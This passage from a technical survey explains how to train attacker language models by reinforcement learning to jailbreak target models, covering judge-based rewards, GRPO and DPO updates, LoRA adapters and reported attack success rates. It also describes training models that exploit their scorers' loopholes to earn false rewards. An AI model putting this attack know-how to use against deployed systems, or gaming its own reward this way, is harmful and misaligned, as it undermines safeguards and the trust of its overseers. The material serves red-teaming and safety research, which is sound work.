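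Their training program already withholds the reward unless it finds the exact value in the text. An exact match is too strict, though, because an attacker may legitimately disguise a value with unusual characters or separators. They therefore compared more flexible checkers on 800 cases written by attackers and 1,200 adapted from a public benchmark. One was Claude Opus 4.8. Another was Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for a fixed question instead of writing text. A third converted the text to an image, transcribed it and looked for a match. The table shows the error rates in percent:

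| Checker | Attacker-written: missed a value that was present | Attacker-written: accepted a value that was absent | Public: missed | Public: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Transcription and matching | 19.0 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Earlier language-model checker | 11.0 | 13.5 | – | – |

Jev and Opus are too close to separate on accuracy, but Jev took a median of 0.18 seconds per check and Opus took 3.6.

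An error rate of 2.5 percent can matter a great deal when real successes are rare. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 texts, half of which omit the value, and the detector misses 5 percent of the values that are present. The 500 texts that contain the value would produce 25 real evasions, of which Jev would confirm about 24. Jev would also wrongly confirm about 12 of the 500 texts that omit it. A third of the rewarded attacks would then be worthless, and training would encourage the attacker to omit the value more often.

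### Credit for the wrong failure

The other test concerns goal integrity. Liu and colleagues took 274 attacks from the logs of earlier runs that Opus 4.8 had scored as breaks, even though its written explanations suggested that the target had failed in some other way. One of them read the goal, the success criterion and the reply in each case, and found that all 274 attacks had missed their goals. Jev rejected 223 of them (81.4 percent), but the other 51 would still have earned a reward.

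The 81 percent is hard to interpret alone, since a judge that rejected everything would score 100 percent on this set. Jev does tend to be strict: on a broader sample of the logs, it reported only 66.5 percent of the breaks that Opus had recorded, although Opus agreed with 98.9 percent of the breaks that Jev reported. The logs don't show how many of the breaks recorded only by Opus were real. If many were, replacing Opus with Jev would remove many correct rewards along with the false ones.

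Liu and colleagues also trained a small open model, Laya, on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7 to 92.3 percent. Laya can stand in for Opus and is much cheaper to run, but it presumably makes some of the same errors, and they didn't report its results on the 274 cases.

The evidence has other limits, which they acknowledge. Only one person reviewed the 274 cases, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. The set contains only suspected errors, and the share of such errors among all attacks is unknown. Most importantly, they didn't train an attacker with the new judge. The tests show that false rewards occur and that another model can catch many of them, but not that catching them produces a better attacker.

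### Multiplying scores and overriding them

Microsoft researchers built two further safeguards into AdvGRPO, the training method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their judge, GPT-4.1, gives each reply three marks out of 10: $a$ for how well it fits the goal, $h$ for how harmful it is and $d$ for how detailed it is. The reward is

$$\frac{a\,(h + d)}{200}$$

Suppose the target gives detailed, harmful instructions for a different crime from the one in the goal, with marks of $a = 1$, $h = 9$ and $d = 9$. This reply would score 0.63 under a simple average but scores 0.09 under the formula. Beutel and colleagues use an average for unsafe content, with half the reward from a judge of the specific goal and half from a general moderation classifier. A reply that is unsafe but misses the goal can therefore earn up to 0.5.

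Multiplication has a flaw too. A reply that fits the goal perfectly and is very detailed but completely harmless ($a = 10$, $h = 0$, $d = 10$) also earns 0.5, because the formula doesn't require both harm and detail.

The judge in AdvGRPO also scores the attacker's message, again multiplying the parts of the score, so that a fluent message that has drifted from the goal scores close to zero. A fixed rule then sets this score to zero if the message contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists. These are signs that the attacker has started to answer the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to do so, which happened often in longer conversations. In co-training, a similar rule gives the defending model no reward when the goal is in English but more than 30 percent of the letters in its reply are non-Latin, so that it can't evade the judge by switching languages.

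For the final evaluation, the researchers used the HarmBench classifier instead of GPT-4.1. By that measure, one of their attackers succeeded on 79.1 percent of held-out AdvBench goals after training, up from 23.3 percent before. An attacker that had only learned to fool GPT-4.1 would not show such a gain unless the classifier could be fooled in the same way.

### When the target's answer varies by chance

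Even a perfect scorer gives an unreliable reward if the target's replies to the same attack vary. If an attack succeeds 30 percent of the time, a single run still scores either 0 or 1, so the attack looks worthless in about seven runs out of ten and perfect in the other three.

Now compare it with a better attack that works 60 percent of the time. The table shows how often the rewards would put the two in the right order, if the runs are independent:

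| | Better attack scores higher | Tie | Worse attack scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of each | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Average of four runs of each | 71% | 19% | 10% |

Averaging four runs helps mainly by breaking ties between attacks. It halves the typical error in the weaker attack's score, from 0.46 to 0.23, but that attack still has a 24 percent chance of failing in all four runs.

The price is four times as many calls to the target and the scorer. In Wen and colleagues' schedule, 99,000 attacks would need almost 400,000 calls. During training, those calls are usually better spent on new attacks. Let $B$ be the variance in true success rates between attacks, and $W$ the average variance from chance within an attack. With a budget of $M$ calls, the variance of the estimated average reward is

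$$\frac{B + W}{M} \;\text{ for } M \text{ attacks run once,} \qquad \frac{4B + W}{M} \;\text{ for } M/4 \text{ attacks run four times}$$

Trying new attacks averages out both the variation between attacks and the chance in each attack's result, while repeating the same attacks reduces only the chance. The variance of the plain policy gradient splits into the same two parts. Repeats make more sense when writing an attack takes more resources than running it. They also make more sense after training, when the tester has to decide which attacks to report, because a list of attacks that each worked once will contain many that succeeded by luck.

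In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much real models' replies vary by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at different temperatures (the setting for how random a model's word choice is). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, the verdict from one reply matched the verdict from many replies 90.3 percent of the time, and using three replies raised this to about 95 percent.

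Always choosing the most likely token does not remove all of this variation. At that setting, 5 to 12 percent of requests still got mixed verdicts, which Larsen attributes to small rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. These were plain requests with no attack attached. Larsen found that the models were less consistent on requests they complied with more often, so replies to a half-successful attacker probably vary more.

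### Why training finds the scorer's mistakes

Averaging over runs reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the scorer makes consistently on certain kinds of output. Such a mistake can be too rare to notice in a random sample and still come to dominate training.

Suppose one attack in 1,000 does no harm but is always scored as a success, while the rest really succeed 5 percent of the time. At first the reported success rate is 5.1 percent, and only one reported success in 50 is false. If each round of training doubles the odds of producing a falsely scored attack, these attacks make up about half of the total after ten rounds. The reported success rate is then 53 percent, while the real one has dropped to 2.5 percent.

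Sampling many attempts can produce false successes even without any training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and stops when the judge flags a reply. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

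Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied which of a judge's mistakes a model in training finds first. They trained a small model to solve maths problems, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accepted a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as correct answers. The untrained model almost never wrote such things (19 times in 174,760 responses), and in control runs it didn't learn to within 300 steps. They then planted 14 of these patterns in the model's fine-tuning data at different rates. A pattern took over in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take over had the highest "exposure", which is how often the model writes the pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Ranking the patterns by the judge's error rate alone identified the right one in only six of these runs.

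The study used mathematics problems, one small model and loopholes that the researchers had made artificially common, so its numbers don't carry over to red teaming. But the logic does, so before training, testers can sample the untrained attacker, look for attacks that score well without doing harm, and close the common loopholes first. They should be most careful with robust targets, because loopholes took over only on hard problems, where a false success was often the only reward in its group.

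The direction of a scorer's errors matters too. On one set of human-labelled replies, Lee and colleagues found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies as safe and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A model learning to refuse could exploit those 30 errors, but an attacker would only lose rewards to them, because it gains when harmless replies are flagged as harmful. Jev did accept 51 false breaks in Liu and colleagues' test, so a judge can be safe on one question and not on another.

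Testers can watch for exploitation with a second scorer that never feeds into the reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) did this for maths training. At each checkpoint, the researchers used GPT-4o to score responses to 1,000 training questions and compared its scores with the training reward. A widening gap showed that the model was exploiting its scorer. The method fails if both scorers make the same mistakes, which is common. Llama-Guard-3, Meta's safety classifier, missed 15 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev had missed, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes disagreed with the human labels even when they were nearly unanimous.

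Somebody therefore has to keep reading samples of the rewarded attacks throughout training. A check at the start can be misleading even without an adversary. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers had tuned to 80 percent agreement with human labels on a small set of software projects. On the full set, agreement was 51.9 percent.

Fixing one loophole may not help for long. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to block one pattern, but another took over every time. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had previously taken over, the new one took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the old one had.

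## The group-relative update, step by step

Once every attack has a reward, the training program uses the rewards to update the attacker's weights. Most recent attackers learn by GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a language model on mathematics. That model wrote 64 answers to each question, while attackers usually write 8 to 16 attacks for each goal.

### From rewards to advantages

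The program samples $G$ attacks for one goal and collects their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. It then computes an advantage for each attack:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

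Suppose two of eight attacks succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8} = 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero.

| Successes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
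|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight rewards are equal, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Programs therefore either set the advantages to zero or add a tiny constant to $\sigma$, which also makes the advantages zero. In both cases, the rewards produce no update. A variant called DAPO discards such groups and samples others in their place.

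Subtracting the group's average seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the attack it applies to, because each attack's own reward is part of the average. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show why this does no harm. Let $b_i$ be the average reward of the other attacks in the group, which is a valid baseline. Then

$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

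For each successful attack in the example, the other seven attacks have an average reward of 1/7, so $R_i - b_i$ is 0.857. Using the full average instead gives seven eighths of that, or 0.75. It shrinks every difference by the same factor, which a slightly larger learning rate would undo.

### The clipped objective

GRPO adjusts the attacker's weights $\theta$ to increase this quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

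- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over goals and over the groups of attacks sampled for them.
- $T_i$ is the number of tokens in attack $i$, and $t$ counts through them.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current attacker gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it had when the attacker wrote the attack.
- $\varepsilon$ sets how far that ratio can move before clipping applies. It is commonly 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.
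- $D_{i,t}$ is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and $\beta$ is its weight.

At the first step after sampling, the attacker has not yet changed, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient of the main term is then the advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability, as in the basic policy gradient. Clipping matters when the program takes several steps on the same batch, because after the first step the attacker differs from the one that wrote the attacks.

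Suppose a token in a successful attack has an original probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 1.73. If its probability rises to 0.11, the ratio is 1.1 and the term is 1.90. The term reaches 2.08 at a probability of 0.12 and stays there at higher probabilities, so there is no further benefit to making the token more likely. In a failed attack, the benefit of making a token with the same original probability less likely stops when its probability falls to 0.08.

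Even with clipping, the probability can move beyond those limits, because all the tokens share the same weights and an update meant for one attack can change the probabilities in another. If the probability of a token from a failed attack rises to 0.15, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped value, so the objective still pushes the probability down.

The penalty for each token is

$$D_{i,t} = e^{\delta} - \delta - 1, \qquad \delta = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

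where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference policy and the current attacker give to the token. The reference policy is usually the attacker's starting model, which the program can recover by switching off the LoRA adapter. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the attacker writes its text from its current probabilities, the expected penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

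For a single token, however, the penalty is much larger when the token has become less likely than when it has become more likely. It is 5.9 for a token that is a thousand times more likely than under the reference policy and 992 for one that is a thousand times less likely.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick derive a simple expression for one group's update, before clipping, length adjustments or the penalty. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of log-probability for the successful attacks and $\bar{s}_-$ the average for the failures. The update is

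$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

The update shifts the attacker towards its successful attempts and away from its failed ones, by an amount that depends on how mixed the results were. Without the division by $\sigma$, the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. If the gradients of successes and failures differ by the same amount in both groups, a group with one success in eight would then produce an update 44 percent as large as that of an evenly split group, compared with 66 percent under GRPO.

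*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the same change when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates, arguing that lopsided groups get larger advantages than evenly split ones. However, only the rarer result in a lopsided group gets a larger advantage. The average size of the group's advantages and the multiplier on its update are both smaller than in an evenly split group.

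The division also changes what training maximises. Bay and Yearick show that, with large groups, GRPO maximises the average over goals of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than of $p$, the attacker's success rate on a goal. A gain of one percentage point on a goal with a 5 percent success rate therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain at 50 percent. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

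A red-teamer may want this bias, since hard goals are often interesting. But it also amplifies scoring errors. If all eight attacks fail and the scorer wrongly accepts one, that attack gets an advantage of +2.65. In a group of 16, it would get +3.87.

Larger groups give a stronger update on hard goals. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on average, eight samples give 93 percent of the large-group update at a 50 percent success rate but only 54 percent at a 5 percent success rate. At the 5 percent success rate, reaching 95 percent of the large-group update takes 69 samples. These figures come from a simplified one-parameter model, so they are only a rough guide to how group size matters.

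### REINFORCE, PPO and DPO

The main alternatives to GRPO differ in what they need besides the attacks:

| Method | What it needs | What it compares an attack with |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Rewards | Nothing, or any valid baseline |
| PPO | Rewards and a learned value model | The value model's prediction |
| GRPO | Rewards for several attacks on the same goal | The group's average |
| DPO | Pairs of attacks, with one marked as better | The other attack in the pair |

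REINFORCE is the simplest method and can be used with one attack per goal. GRPO takes its clipping from proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO also uses a value model to predict the expected reward, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that this model is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO saves memory by doing without it, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt. Against a hosted target, each extra sample is another paid request, so using GRPO can increase spending on queries.

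DPO, or direct preference optimisation, works without numerical rewards. Given a better attack $x_w$ and a worse one $x_l$ for the same goal, it minimises

$$-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)}\right]\right)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the attacker raises the probability of the better attack relative to the worse one, measured against the reference policy. A group with two successes and six failures can supply 12 such pairs. A group of eight failures supplies none if the scorer returns only 0 or 1. A judge that compares attacks directly may still identify which failure came closer to success.

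Pairs are especially easy to obtain for a defender. In Tava's co-trained runs, for example, each successful attack yields a pair with a short refusal as the better reply and the target's harmful answer as the worse one.

### Is GRPO stable when both sides learn?

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender at the same time, using a method they call AdvGame. In their GRPO version, the rewards fluctuated sharply and the defender's performance declined. The DPO version learned steadily and produced a safer defender, so they chose DPO.

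Their comparison changed more than the algorithm, though. The GRPO version used a judge that scored one reply at a time, while the DPO version used a judge that compared two. The DPO version also generated its text from a moving average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Paulus and colleagues tested DPO without each of these features. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, against the trained defender on HarmBench and two other sets of jailbreaks:

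| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| DPO, full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO, judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO, no averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Without either the judge or the averaging, DPO loses most of its lead and does worse than GRPO on WildJailbreak, so these two features seem to account for much of the difference. Paulus and colleagues say that GRPO might do better with other settings or a better reward.

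By contrast, *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes all four versions of its GRPO co-training as stable, with three random seeds run for each. Three of the versions each left out one part of the full method, and none of these parts was necessary for stability: separate treatment of the reward channels, longer turns for each model (ten steps instead of one), and a first stage that trained the attacker alone.

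But the Microsoft researchers judged stability by whether the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests, whereas Paulus and colleagues looked at swings in both models' rewards. A defender could stay helpful throughout while its resistance to attacks rose and fell. The two teams also used different judges and training code, and nobody has compared their recipes with everything else held equal.

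Stability also didn't show which method produces the safer defender. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 31.7 percent of the time against the GRPO defender trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, compared with 8.5 percent against AdvGame's defender. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, the GRPO defender answered 95.6 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 81.2 percent for AdvGame's. However, the Microsoft researchers took the AdvGame figures from the earlier paper, where the same untrained model scored 82.4 percent on XSTest. It scored 95.6 percent in their tests, so nearly all of the GRPO defender's apparent advantage on XSTest comes from the difference in measurement.

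A frozen target gives the attacker a fixed objective, which removes one possible cause of instability. The attacker's own updates can still go wrong, and several choices within GRPO affect how likely this is.

### Dividing by length

GRPO's original objective averages over the tokens in each attack before averaging over attacks. A failed attack with an advantage of −0.58 therefore gets a penalty of 0.0115 per token if it is 50 tokens long, but only 0.0019 if it is 300. Short successes are likewise reinforced more per token than long ones.

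*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified this length bias in mathematics training, where GRPO's answers kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of each answer's length, produced substantially shorter wrong answers. All five open-source PPO implementations that the researchers examined also divided by length, so the bias isn't limited to GRPO. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found a similar effect in a form of supervised training, where a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

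Dividing by length can also help, by keeping long attacks from dominating the update. With a constant divisor, a 300-token attack contributes six times as many equally weighted terms as a 50-token attack. Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank average within each attack to prevent this. *Learning to Attack and Defend* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, which weights all tokens equally, much as a constant does.

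Attacks can get longer even without the bias. Tava's studies used a constant divisor of 300, but in the three runs of *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the average attack still grew to 1.2, 1.9 and 2.1 times its original length. Longer attacks may have worked better, so a tester who sees attacks getting longer should compare success rates at different lengths before attributing the growth to the loss function.

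### A floor under the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference into a large advantage when the rewards are graded. Suppose half the attacks in a group score 0.10 and the other half score 0.12. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed and half had succeeded completely. If the gap of 0.02 is only noise in the judge's scores, that noise affects the update as much as a real difference between failure and success would.

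Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by adding 0.1 to the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages in this example to ±0.09. In a group where half the attacks score 0.1 and half score 0.9, the advantages would shrink only from ±1 to ±0.8. The program also skips any group whose standard deviation is below 0.001.

A floor on the standard deviation is much less useful when rewards are 0 or 1, because a group of 16 that contains both rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. Tava's program therefore adds only a millionth to the standard deviation, to avoid dividing by zero.

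Liu and colleagues also limit advantages to between −4 and 4. In their runs of 12 attacks per goal, this limit could never apply, because no advantage in a group of 12 can exceed $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, even without the floor. It could apply only in groups of 18 or more.

### How strongly to hold the attacker back

The weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* used 0, which removes the penalty. To train attackers, Tava used 0.005, Liu and colleagues used 0.02, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* used 0.1.

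The argument for removing the penalty depends on the scorer. A learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy near such text. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't have this weakness, so the penalty is less necessary. Removing it also saves memory and computation. By the same reasoning, an attacker scored by a parser needs the penalty less than one scored by a judge model. Paulus and colleagues give another reason to keep the penalty, which applies to both attackers: it keeps their language readable.

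These weights are hard to compare between studies. A weight of 0.02 is not necessarily four times as strong in practice as 0.005, because the penalty's effect depends on the size of the advantages. Anything that makes the advantages smaller, such as a floor under the standard deviation, makes the same weight more restrictive. The learning rate and the number of steps per batch also affect how far the attacker can drift.

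### Four stabilisers, and spikes in spite of them

Tava's program combines four measures to keep the attacker usable throughout training:

- **A constant length divisor.** Every token's contribution is divided by 300, the maximum attack length, to avoid the length bias.
- **Limits on the size of an update.** If fewer than 64 attacks have a non-zero advantage, the program skips the update, because a handful of attacks is too little to learn from. It uses at most 512 attacks, eight at a time, so an update has no more than 64 steps.
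- **A warm-up.** The learning rate rises gradually over the first four steps. The optimiser, the algorithm that sets the size of each step, starts afresh with every update and has no history of gradients to rely on, so its early steps can be erratic.
- **Ratio clipping.** This uses the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, and it is necessary because the attacker changes during the 64 steps.

The mean KL divergence from the starting model still spiked briefly. In the first twelve updates, it stayed below 3 with four exceptions. In the run with a frozen target, it was 192 after the first update and 2,562 after the second. In the co-trained run, it was 390 after the second update and 46 after the sixth, and it spiked again to 979 at update 18. The gradient norm (overall size) also reached 10,178, although the program scales any gradient with a norm above 1 down to a norm of 1 before using it.

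The lopsided penalty formula probably explains numbers this large. If Tava measured divergence with the same formula, a few tokens could produce them. The average would reach 2,562 if only one token in a thousand had become about 2.6 million times less likely than under the starting model. The spikes would then mean that an update had made a few tokens nearly impossible, not that the attacker's writing had changed completely. The penalty would also produce enormous gradients on those tokens, pulling their probabilities back up, which fits how quickly the divergence fell again.

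Learning by the target can't explain the early spikes. The co-trained target was first updated only after the attacker's second update, so until then the two runs had identical settings. Yet the mean divergence after the attacker's first update was 2.23 in one run and 192 in the other. The difference came from chance variation in training, which is a good reason not to judge a setting from a single run.

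Halving the learning rate seemed to help. In a third run, which was co-trained, the divergence never rose above 1.2 in the first 19 updates, then reached 4.2 at the twentieth. But the attacker learned more slowly. After 12 updates, 16 percent of its test attacks succeeded, compared with 50 percent in the co-trained run at the full rate. Tava's experiments always used the four stabilisers together, so they can't show how much any one contributed or how much worse training would have been without them all.

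### Several rewards at once

Some attackers receive more than one reward, as in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, where the judge scores both the target's reply and the attacker's message. Adding the scores and applying GRPO to the total gives the most influence to the score that varies most, whatever weights the tester chose.

Consider four attacks on a difficult target. The reply score has a weight of 1 and the message score has a weight of 0.5, the weights that the Microsoft researchers used:

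| Attack | Reply score | Message score | Advantage from the weighted total | Advantage from separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.63 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | +0.63 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +1.26 | +1.34 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −1.26 | −1.34 |

Attack 1 made a little progress with the target, and attack 2 made none but was better written. Attack 2 has the higher weighted total, even though the reply score has twice the weight of the message score, because the message scores differ by 0.6 and the reply scores by only 0.1.

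The last column uses the method from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a project at NVIDIA. For each kind of reward, the program subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then applies the weights, adds the results and rescales the sums across the whole batch, which in this example is the four attacks. Each reward now has the influence its weight implies, and attack 1 scores higher than attack 2.

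Adding rewards first can also hide real differences. With two attacks and two rewards of 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages under GRPO as totals of 0 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap. *GDPO* gives the better attack an advantage of 0.71 when it wins on one reward and 1.41 when it wins on both, before the rescaling. (The paper uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which is why these aren't 1 and 2.)

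The evidence that separate normalisation helps in red teaming is modest. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, WildJailbreak attacks on the trained defender succeeded 21.8 percent of the time with separate normalisation and 30.4 percent with a weighted sum, averaged over three runs. But the weighted-sum results had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, and the experiment measured the defender, not the attacker.

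Separate normalisation also magnifies small differences. If the gap of 0.1 between the reply scores were judge noise, the method would have promoted attack 1 for no reason. Nor does it help when the main reward is the same for the whole group. If every attack fails completely, only the message scores differ, and the attacker learns to write higher-scoring messages that still fail. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem in mathematics training, where wrong answers can earn a positive advantage just for being short, and uses a single 0-or-1 reward where possible. *GDPO* suggests counting the easier reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. For an attacker, that would prevent failed attacks from earning credit for their messages, but it would also remove the only guidance available while nothing succeeds.

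### Training from stored scores

GRPO needs very little information about the target, and it can compute an update without the target's replies. The program needs the goals, the attacks, their advantages and, for clipping, the probabilities the attacker assigned to its tokens when it generated them.

This is why Liu and colleagues' trainer never has to contact the target. It receives each batch with the advantages already computed and updates the LoRA adapter. The system then merges the adapter into the attacker's weights and loads the new attacker for the next round. The trainer works the same way whether the score came from a judge model, a fixed rule or a classifier.

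This separation lets a company testing its own products run the trainer on a machine with no access to the application, or run the two parts in turn on the same hardware. Because the batch is stored, someone can also check its rewards and correct any errors before they affect the attacker.

Stored attacks go out of date, however. Their advantages were computed for the attacker that wrote them, and each update makes them less accurate for the current attacker. Liu and colleagues pass through each batch only once and leave out the probability ratio, which makes their update closer to REINFORCE with a group baseline than to full GRPO. Reusing a batch many times would require the ratio and clipping, and eventually new attacks.

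If a provider updates a hosted target model between rounds, comparisons within each group remain fair because all the attacks in it faced the same version. If the update comes while the system is collecting a group, some attacks will have faced an easier target than others, and the attacker will learn from a difference unrelated to the attacks' quality. Sending all the attacks for one goal close together reduces that risk, and recording the time of each request makes it possible to find and discard the affected groups.

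## Choosing the attacker: starting model, adapter and number of turns

Training an attacker requires choosing a starting model, how much of it to train, and how many messages it may send to the target. Most recent studies start from an open model of 7 to 14 billion parameters and train only a LoRA adapter.

### How a LoRA adapter works

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists mostly of large weight matrices. For each matrix $W$ that it adapts, LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

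$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, then $A$ is $r$ by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by $r$. The number $r$ is the rank, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the change. At rank 16, $A$ condenses the 4,096 inputs into 16 numbers, and $B$ expands them into 4,096 outputs. Together the two matrices contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, about 0.8 percent of the roughly 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so before training, the attacker behaves exactly like the original model.

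Training an adapter instead of the whole model mainly saves memory. Each weight being trained needs storage for its gradient and the optimiser's running averages, often at higher precision than the weight itself. Thinking Machines estimate that training a whole model usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running it, whereas training an adapter takes only slightly more. They also put the compute needed for LoRA at about 67 percent of that for full training.

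Switching the adapter off gives the reference policy, so the program also doesn't need a second copy of the model. For a 14-billion-parameter attacker, that saves about 28 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16-bit precision.

### Ten attackers on one model

Because an adapter is small, a server can hold one base model and many adapters. Ziakas and colleagues used this to train ten adapters on Mistral-7B, each with its own attack style, such as slang, role play or historical scenarios. At test time, a bandit algorithm chooses which adapter writes the next attack and learns from whether the target's reply was unsafe. One of the two algorithms they tried uses the most successful style so far 90 percent of the time and a random style otherwise. The other, UCB, gives a bonus to styles it has rarely tried.

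With one attack per goal against Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained attacker using randomly chosen styles succeeded 38.5 percent of the time. The bandit alone raised this to 50.9 percent, training alone to 55.8 percent, and both together to 58.7 percent. The bandit added only 2.9 points to the trained attackers' success rate, or about three goals if the test used the usual fifth of AdvBench. Success meant only that the reply contained no refusal phrase.

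They also suggest that the bandit's favourite styles reveal where a target is weak, but the two algorithms often favoured different styles. Against GPT-3.5, UCB chose historical scenarios most often (34.7 percent of attacks), while the greedier algorithm chose uncommon dialects 71.3 percent of the time. Against GPT-4o, the favourites were historical scenarios and slang. A greedy algorithm can settle on whatever happened to work early, so a tester who wants to find a target's weaknesses would do better to try every style equally often.

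In a separate experiment, Ziakas and colleagues compared their usual reward, which comes from a safety classifier applied to the prompt, with one based on the target's reply. With 20 tries per goal, the attacker rewarded for its prompts succeeded on 56 percent of goals against Llama-3.1-8B and 82 percent against Qwen3-8B. The attacker rewarded for the target's replies succeeded on 46 and 76 percent, and took 42 hours to train instead of 24. This weakens the case for training against a target, but the training data overlapped with the test goals, and allowing 20 tries favours an attacker with more varied prompts. The prompt-rewarded attacker's prompts were slightly more varied.

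### Ranks, models and hardware

The adapters in recent studies vary more in size than the models do. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a 14-billion-parameter attacker onto one graphics card by storing the base model's weights in 4 bits each. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot in about 39 hours on four cards.

| Study | Attacker's base model | Rank | Adapted matrices | Hardware |
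|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziakas and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 8 | Attention only | One A100 (80 GB) |
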